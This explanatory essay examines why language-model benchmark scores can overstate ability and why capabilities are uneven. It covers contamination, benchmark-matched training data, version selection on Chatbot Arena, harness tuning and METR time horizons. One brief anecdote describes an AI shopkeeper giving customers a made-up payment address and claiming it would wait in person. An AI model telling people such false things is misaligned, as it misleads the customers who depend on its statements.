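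Spiesberger and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of the benchmark questions in about 260 gigabytes of training text. They converted both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings, and used a language model to judge whether the closest matches were real duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of a set of Codeforces contest problems.

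The researchers then tried the filters that several developers have described. For example, GPT-3's filter looked for 13 matching words in a row, and GPT-4's looked for 50 matching characters. No filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. This result somewhat understates how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and presumably removed the easiest cases. Still, when a developer reports removing test questions with such a filter, readers can conclude little more than that it removed near-verbatim copies.

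To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or near-duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark and extra training | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, near-duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
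| MBPP, none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, near-duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

MuSR tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Olmo 3 gained about 20 points even on stories it had never seen, but nothing on a related set of detective puzzles. It had apparently learned how MuSR's stories work rather than how to solve mysteries in general, though its score on the detective puzzles was so close to chance that a real improvement might not have shown up. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, training on exact copies helped mostly with the exercises the model had practised. Training on near-duplicates helped with both the practised and unpractised halves of the test, and also raised the score on HumanEval, a similar test, by nearly 12 points. Practising varied small programs evidently taught the model some programming.

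Those amounts were large, so the researchers also tested a more natural one. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise, and they fine-tuned three models on data that contained near-duplicates of half of MuSR at that rate. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The rate may also be too high for most benchmarks, because MBPP consists of exercises that any programming textbook would include. Olmo 3's data contained no natural near-duplicates of MuSR.

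### Text chosen or written to match a benchmark

Developers can't train on everything on the web, so they filter it for quality. They usually judge a filter by training a model on the filtered text and running benchmarks, so the benchmarks influence which documents are kept, even if nobody tries to choose documents that match them.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, describes a method for deliberately selecting training text that resembles benchmarks. The method ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a small classifier to predict the ranking, and keeps the top 10%. It uses only the examples that benchmark authors set aside for training, never the test questions. The researchers selected one set of text to resemble ten standard benchmarks and another to resemble 39 others, and compared both with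 text selected by a widely used general filter. Each model had seven billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Text selected to resemble | Average on the ten | Average on the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| The ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Neither (general filter) | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Aiming training at the ten standard benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 2.1. Narrower targets hurt other scores more. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on text that resembled PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, scored 27% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. A model trained on text that resembled MMLU scored 53%. However, matching the ten benchmarks let a model reach the general filter's results with about 55% of the computation, a large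 saving for a developer who wants the abilities they test.

When the web has too little suitable text, developers generate more. They typically take an existing problem, have a model change the story or the numbers, have a stronger model write out a solution, and keep the solutions that pass a check. If the original problems come from a benchmark or its practice set, the new ones are deliberate near-duplicates. This sort of rewriting raised MuSR scores by 20 points but did almost nothing for ZebraLogic scores, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that one combination of changes lowered the model's accuracy on ZebraLogic by more than eight points.

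### Training environments that resemble a benchmark

RLVR needs tasks that a program can check, and the method used to build a good benchmark can also produce such tasks for training. For example, the steps that turned bug fixes on GitHub into SWE-bench tasks can also create training environments, in which a model attempts a fix and earns a reward if the tests pass.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes the move from benchmarks to training environments as a major trend. SWE-Gym, one of the first open collections, had 2,438 tasks. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), a later project made tens of thousands of tasks by planting artificial faults in real programs, and SWE-Universe then reached about a million.

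Training on these tasks can raise benchmark scores. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from about 32% to 42% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages. *daVinci-Env* (2026) built 45,320 environments from about 12,800 projects. Fine-tuning on the best of these environments produced a model that scored 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified and also improved at mathematics, science questions and other kinds of coding.

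Those wider gains suggest that models learn more from the practice than the form of one benchmark. But the environments use the same kind of task as SWE-bench, in which someone has already described the fault and tests already exist to confirm the repair. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) therefore argues that progress on SWE-bench alone is not enough, and that developers should train and test coding models on several kinds of task.

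### Practice in the format of the test

A model can fail a test question that it could otherwise answer because it doesn't give the answer in the required form. On MMLU, it has to name one of four lettered options, a format that is rare on ordinary web pages. Developers can fix this by adding question-and-answer material to the pretraining data.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it misconduct. They wanted to know how much of the apparent progress in language models it explained, so they compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when technical reports were starting to mention such practices. They fitted this equation to the scores, leaving random noise aside:

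A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining computation, c is the level of computation at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems.

The researchers then gave all 56 models the same additional training for each benchmark and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from chance.

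Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the MMLU gap. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually don't show a model the answer options but check which answer it rates as the most probable continuation. Newer models had no real advantage in that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. Their lead on MMLU vanished when the options were removed. At equal computation, newer models were better at multiple choice but did not know more.

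The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches a model mathematics as well as a format, so the older models may have caught up by learning mathematics that the newer ones already knew.

The paper's remedy is to give every model the same practice before comparing them. Before the practice, Qwen 1.5 looked far better than Llama 2, and Pythia did no better than guessing, but afterwards all three model families followed similar trends. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* applied the remedy to 61 models on 24 benchmarks. According to PaperNotes' summary of that paper, the average agreement between rankings on different benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's τ, a scale on which 1 means identical order. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time on average before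 the practice and 88% afterwards.

But the choice of practice material can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the practice set. In their alternative, which needs no practice set, the model first does reinforcement learning on a single question with its answer. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, earning a reward whenever an attempt agrees with the majority of its attempts at the same question.

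They used this to compare a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The published scores of those versions averaged 27 points higher. After every model had done the practice, nearly all of the gap disappeared. The exceptions included a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and that model kept its lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But the practice they gave the base model was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the model received much the same training as some of the fine-tuned versions it caught up with. The experiment shows that the expensive fine-tuning was often unnecessary, but the fine-tuned versions may still have learned something useful.

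### Picking the version that scores best

When a developer releases whichever version scored best, part of that score is luck, as in the earlier example of twenty equally good versions. How much is luck depends on the number of versions and on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. The table shows how far, on average, the best score exceeds the versions' true ability. The last two columns again assume a true success rate of 70%.

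| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess on 500 questions | Excess on 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points | 12.9 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 points | 16.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 points | 18.8 points |

If the versions' errors are independent, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions of a model looks about one and a half standard errors better than it is. But versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so their scores differ less and the effect is smaller.

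Versions also differ in real ability, so the highest-scoring one tends to be better than average. If true abilities vary as much as measurement errors do, about half of its lead over the average version is real. That advantage is in whatever the benchmark measures, which may not be what a user needs.

### Llama 4 and private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

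In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. The announcement, which Willison quotes, credited an "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on the leaderboard. People could not download that version. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the listed name included "Experimental". But readers could not tell from the leaderboard that the result did not apply to the public model.

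LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also published over 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The public version later ranked below several older models. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

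The experimental version may well have deserved its score, since voters preferred its answers. The announcement was misleading because it used that score to promote a different model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then showed how common private testing on the leaderboard was. The researchers identified 27 unnamed versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google. A company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, look at the scores and publish only one. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor whose models also appear on the leaderboard.

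To measure the effect of choosing which score to publish, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four entries from other companies ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of this size is ordinary chance, but a company could still have gained four places by publishing the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

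LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that any company may test several versions, that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere had itself tested nine models before release in 2025. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and predicts that even this gain will disappear as new votes arrive. The 11-point estimate is plausible, because the standard error with 3,000 votes is roughly six points, for which the table above would predict a gain of about 14.

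Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures were inconsistent. They gave about 100 points from ten versions in a summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. LMArena correctly objects that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions to differ. It had earlier replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, which disappointed Willison. That reply was weaker, because a company that releases its top-scoring version will still have a score inflated by luck until enough new votes come in.

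The LMArena leaderboard's May 2025 policy still allows private testing, but if a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

Collecting fresh votes on a model removes the effect of luck on its score, but not the effect of specialised training. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena conversations in the fine-tuning data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same data did little to improve performance on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about how people would vote.

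### Tuning the harness

A developer can also raise the score by adjusting the software around the model instead of the model itself. Some adjustments, such as an instruction to reproduce a fault before trying to repair it, help with any work of the same type, while others help only on the benchmark. For instance, an instruction to keep every change small would help on SWE-bench Verified, where most repairs are short, but would hinder someone who wants to reorganise a large program.

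Readers often can't tell which sort of tuning is behind a score. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes a week in September when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Judging by the published coding scores, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubts that this was the true order, because the companies said very little about the harness, the instructions or the number of attempts used for each score.

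### Why developers aim at benchmarks

Research teams can train toward benchmarks without intending to deceive anyone. They need to know each week whether their changes are helping, and they can get benchmark results within hours, while evidence from customers arrives after release. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that raising scores is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models.

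Developers that avoid training for benchmarks are also at a disadvantage when their competitors don't. In the comparison by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models with less practice in the test's format trailed by 7 points on one famous benchmark and 19 on another. Few buyers would have known that the gap came mostly from preparation. Developers also gain little from being honest about their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues worry that their findings could discourage openness, because the developer whose mistakes became public was the one that had published its data.

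### Where teaching ends

Developers can reasonably argue that most of this training is ordinary teaching. Medical students study what their exams cover, and people accept this because the exams cover what doctors need to know. Similarly, if customers want software repaired, the obvious way to prepare a model is to train it on thousands of software repairs. LMArena makes the same argument about private testing, and The Decoder quotes its view that helping models suit the preferences of millions of people is "a positive thing".

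Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training models on the test task to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban this training, and athletes everywhere took it up. The researchers think banning training on the test task would be as futile as banning altitude training, because nobody can reliably detect when a model has been trained this way. Hardt, one of the three researchers, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults.

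Almost everyone agrees that training on the test questions invalidates a score, but there is more disagreement about near-duplicates. Training on a program that flattens a list, for example, contaminates a score meant to show that a model can solve unfamiliar problems, but it is part of learning Python if the user wants a model that can write common programs. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the broader objection that developers may no longer need models to handle unfamiliar tasks if training can cover all the common ones. They reply that developers should then say so openly, and that doing well across familiar tasks may still not mean a model can handle new ones.

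Giving models equal practice before testing is also open to dispute. It is a good way to compare models that a company plans to fine-tune. But someone who will use a model as it comes has less reason to care how good it could become, and is better off with one that can already handle the format of the work.

The dispute is easier to settle for a particular claim than in general. If a developer trains a model on 45,000 software repairs and reports that it repairs software well, that description is fair. To show that the model has become a better software engineer, the developer would need results on work unlike the training tasks.

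### What a model's documentation can reveal

Developers describe their training in technical reports and in shorter documents called model cards or system cards. Readers can check these documents for the following information.

| Possible influence on the score | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Leaked questions | The filter, the number of matches, and the score without the affected questions |
| Near-duplicates | A search that compares meanings as well as wording |
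| Matched or synthetic text | The benchmarks that guided the choice of data, and the source of the starting problems |
| Training environments | Whether any project or website appears in both training and test |
| Format practice | Question-and-answer data in pretraining, and a score in another format |
| Choice of version | The number of versions tested, and whether the best-scoring one is the one on sale |
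| Harness | The full instructions, tools and retries, and a score in a common harness |

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) documents its check for overlap between training data and benchmarks well. It compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. It also specifies that the comparison used the complete instructions for each task instead of summaries. Checking trillions of tokens of web text this thoroughly is much harder, so a clean result for the final stage of training doesn't rule out leaks of test items into the pretraining data.

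Developers can also report scores on benchmarks they did not target. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend publishing each target score next to one from a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. If only the target score rises, the gain is probably narrow. Readers can make a rough comparison themselves when an outside organisation has tested the same model on a newer or less well-known benchmark.

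Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that most language models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders can't calculate them without access to the training data. Missing figures are too common to be evidence of cheating, but without them readers have no grounds for assuming that a score is unaffected by overlap.

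## Why abilities come out uneven

A model can solve problems from elite mathematics contests and fail at errands that a new office worker would manage. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes an AI system that ran a small shop for employees of the AI company Anthropic. It took payments through the app Venmo but sometimes gave customers a made-up payment address. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it began selling metal objects without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them. It also told a customer it would be waiting by the store in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

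People in the field call this sort of capability profile "jagged". Toner traces the word to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick and says the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped popularise it.

A contest problem contains everything needed to solve it, has one right answer, and resembles thousands of older problems with published solutions. An AI running a shop, by contrast, has to notice that it doesn't know what tungsten costs, even though nothing in the customer's request indicates this.

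### What training can reward

RLVR requires every attempt to be marked, so it works best where marking is automatic, cheap and quick. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 problems with 16 attempts at each, there are 1.6 million attempts to mark. A program that marks them for a cent each costs $16,000. Experts who spend half an hour on each attempt at $100 an hour cost $80 million, and the work occupies about 400 of them for a year. If the attempts are business plans and the only test is whether they make money, the developer has to wait a year for each round of results, many of which will depend on luck.

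Karpathy listed similar conditions in his 2025 essay *Verifiability*. The model must be able to restart the task, make many attempts, and receive a reward for each automatically.

Developers can still train models on other kinds of work by paying people to choose the better of two answers, or by having another model mark answers against a list of criteria. But these rewards are noisier and favour whatever impresses the marker. A legal memo may win a comparison because it reads well, even though its argument would fail in court.

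For many tasks, a program can check only part of the work. It can confirm that the figures in a market report add up, but not that the report covers the right competitors. Training a model on such reports could quickly improve its arithmetic but barely improve its choice of competitors.

Evaluators also prefer tasks that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this tilts benchmarks toward clear-cut tasks and away from the messiness of real work. The easiest tasks to test are therefore largely the easiest to train on. If a model succeeds on 90% of checkable tasks and 50% of the rest, it scores 86% on a benchmark where nine tasks in ten are checkable, but it succeeds on only 70% of the tasks in a job where half are. The model would also score 86% on new questions with the same mix as the benchmark, so none of this difference is inflation.

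### How far practice in mathematics carries over

Uneven rewards would matter little if gains on the rewarded tasks spread to all other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do by training two copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. They fine-tuned one copy on a larger model's worked solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. They trained the other on the same questions with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. They then gave both copies twelve tests, ten of which appear here.

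| Test | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
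| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised all twelve scores. Fine-tuning did nearly as well on mathematics but lowered six of the ten scores in the table, some drastically. A third copy, fine-tuned on solutions without the long working, also lost 28 points on IFEval.

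The gains from reinforcement learning mostly shrank as the tests became less like mathematics, from 43 points on AIME to 15 on science, 11 on programming, less than 3 on medicine and less than 1 on following instructions. Planning was an exception, with a gain of 55 points. But all three copies scored between 65% and 70% on that test despite very different results elsewhere, so the original model had probably been failing to answer in the required form. The fall from 35.7% to 2.3% on HaluEval seems more likely to mean that the model stopped giving usable answers than that it forgot how to recognise invented facts.

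Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a single number, the Transferability Index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

A relative gain is the rise in a score divided by the starting score, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. The index for reinforcement learning is 79.6 on the four other reasoning tests, but it falls to about 15 when recalculated from the published scores without ACPBench. On the four tests that need little reasoning, the index is 29.3, or about 5 without CoQA. Practice in mathematics did help on other tests, but by much less than the index implies.

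The researchers also investigated why the two methods differ. Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts the model already makes, whereas fine-tuning pulls the model toward text written by another model. Consistent with this, reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity less on mathematics questions, by 8.5 on the study's scale compared with 19.2 for fine-tuning on long solutions. But this explanation is incomplete, because on tests that need little reasoning, the two copies of the model had changed by almost the same amount, 36.9 and 38.2, yet one had improved and the other had got much worse.

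More than 20 publicly available models showed the same contrast between the two methods, but those models also differ in size, data and much else. The controlled experiment is better evidence, though it covers only one base model and one subject.

### New abilities or more dependable ones

Reinforcement learning could raise a score by teaching a model to solve new problems, or by making it succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

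pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that a model solves once in fifty attempts adds almost nothing to its ordinary score, but the model is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Allowing many attempts per problem (a large k) therefore shows which problems a model can solve at all.

The study compared several families of models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with many attempts. A made-up benchmark of 100 problems shows how both can be true. Before training, the model solves each of 70 problems in 30% of attempts, solves each of another 20 in 2% of attempts, and never solves the last 10. After training, it solves each of the 70 in 80% of attempts and never solves the others.

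| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 56% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 256 | 90% | 70% |

Training has made the model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has reduced the range of problems the model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that the base models already produced the lines of reasoning seen in the trained models, and concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, could add new patterns of reasoning. Huan and colleagues used distillation for the fine-tuning in their experiment, so this method can also damage other abilities.

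One objection is that a large k rewards guessing. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that tries many approaches may get some of its successes this way. But guessing can't explain the results on programming, because random code almost never passes tests.

A second objection is that dependability can amount to a new ability when a task is long. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 99%, the model will complete the task 61% of the time. The base model could do every step, but in practice no user could have got the finished work out of it.

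The result may also depend on how the training proceeds. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If it makes sixteen attempts, they all fail 72% of the time when each has a 2% chance of success, and 98% of the time when each has a 0.1% chance. A curriculum, which starts with easier problems, can raise the chance of success on hard ones before the model reaches them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that such training can take a model beyond its base. The limit Yue and colleagues found may therefore apply to the training recipes of early 2025 rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

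Under either view, RLVR tends to widen existing differences. A base model that succeeds at a task one time in five gets many rewards and improves quickly, while one that never succeeds gets none. Programming and mathematics benefit both from the many worked examples on the web and from having answers that programs can check.

### Where progress has been fastest

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress: Epoch's general capabilities index, the time horizon on software tasks, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones.

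Progress had accelerated on the first three measures, which draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Two straight lines fitted those measures best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on training for such conditions. However, the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the study could have missed a change.

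The timing doesn't prove that RLVR was responsible. Models also began to use much more computation per question in the same few months.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure both sides of the divide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November, which show the time horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year. METR had added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in its original set, and the exponential trend continued.

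The same update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this sort of work too. Their evaluation designs had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar".

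The evidence on judgement is thin. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR has only a few tasks that test judgement, and that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. METR also relied on estimates in an earlier version of the test, where it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It warned that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

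A reanalysis of METR's time-horizon results suggests that the doubling time is more solid than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then really be anywhere between about 4 and 23 hours.

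*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to examine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Difficulty rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time a task takes people is therefore a rough guide to how hard it will be for a model, and rougher still for short tasks.

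*Research acceleration* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures on its own staff's use of AI, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the main results. Between August and mid-October, agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

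Checkability alone doesn't easily explain that second figure, because a program can test code. But this code has to work quickly across many machines, and some faults may appear only under heavy use. The code probably depends on internal systems that no public training material describes. The tasks may also have been longer or harder.

The success rate on work that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on work of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

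*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and performance on open-ended ones. METR's results support the existence of a gap. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because one kind of performance is measured in hours and the other in verbal ratings, and both are improving. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

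### Three explanations for the pattern

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that a model that does extremely well on difficult tests can still introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suggested that research teams design their reinforcement learning with published benchmarks in mind, and that the resulting skills generalise poorly. He compared the model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but then has a less distinguished career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours.

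Karpathy similarly argued in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* that benchmarks almost always have checkable answers, so developers can readily build training environments that closely resemble them. Models then become very good at tasks similar to those in the benchmarks, even if nobody trains them on the test questions. The earlier examples of environments modelled on SWE-bench show how easily this can happen.

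A different explanation is that developers and evaluators both choose programming and mathematics because answers in these subjects are easy to check. This lets developers produce millions of reliable training rewards at low cost, and customers pay for code, so developers would train models on these subjects even if nobody published a score. Good results on benchmarks and on other checkable work would then share a cause, and removing every public benchmark would leave models' strengths and weaknesses much as they are.

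A third view is that unevenness is secondary, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed these correlations in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and found one main dimension, which he interpreted as general capability. A smaller dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude models, separated models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. If most differences between models come from general capability, a broad average of benchmarks should capture them well.

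Epoch AI used a formula of this kind to combine the mathematics benchmarks in its study of acceleration:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. Raising its ability to 2 lifts those chances to 88% and 50%. METR's time horizon uses a similar curve, with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans as the difficulty.

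The formula gives each model a single θ, so it assumes one general ability and can't prove that there is one. Correlations between benchmarks are better evidence, but newer models have had more computation, data and training of every kind, so their scores would rise together even if the underlying abilities were separate. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary across children of different ages because both increase with age.

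The explanations lead to different predictions about a task on which nobody has trained a model.

| Explanation | Prediction for an untrained task |
|---|---|
| Developers copy benchmarks | The model does well only if the task closely resembles a benchmark, even if a program could check it |
| Checkability drives progress | The model does well if the task uses skills from checkable work, whether or not it resembles a benchmark |
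| Models differ mainly in one general ability | Models rank in about the same order as on other tasks |

### Which evidence separates them

Results on WeirdML support the benchmark-copying explanation over checkability. Its scoring is automatic, yet progress did not accelerate under conditions that developers had apparently not prioritised. The Chatbot Arena results also support it. Training on Arena conversations sharply raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, even though no program can establish which of two chat answers is better. Developers can evidently improve a model on a chosen target even if the target has no objectively right answers.

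Progress on METR's longer tasks supports checkability as the explanation for uneven abilities. If models could only repeat skills from familiar benchmarks, their progress should have slowed when METR added harder tasks, but it did not. Developers may well have trained models on similar software work, but that training would have had to cover a broad range of tasks rather than imitate one test. The mathematics experiment also supports some wider transfer, since reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised programming scores by 11 points.

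The general-ability view explains some facts that the other views don't. Models have become better at designing evaluations, which isn't easy to check and isn't tested by any famous benchmark. When researchers gave 61 models equal practice before testing them, the models' rankings were much more similar across benchmarks. Differences in preparation had been hiding part of what the models had in common.

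But a shared ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the organisation's own work, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. This is compatible with one strong general factor, just as all the pupils in a class can improve in every subject and keep the same ranking but still fail chemistry.

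The three explanations therefore mostly answer different questions. General ability is the best guide to which of two models will do better on an unfamiliar task. Checkability helps predict which kinds of work models currently do well, and benchmark-targeted training explains unusually high scores in narrow areas. A direct test would compare tasks from the same occupation that take people equally long, varying only whether a program can check them and whether they resemble a well-known benchmark.

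### How to guess where a task falls

The following procedure gives a rough prediction before any testing. The example is an insurance company that wants a model to process household repair claims.

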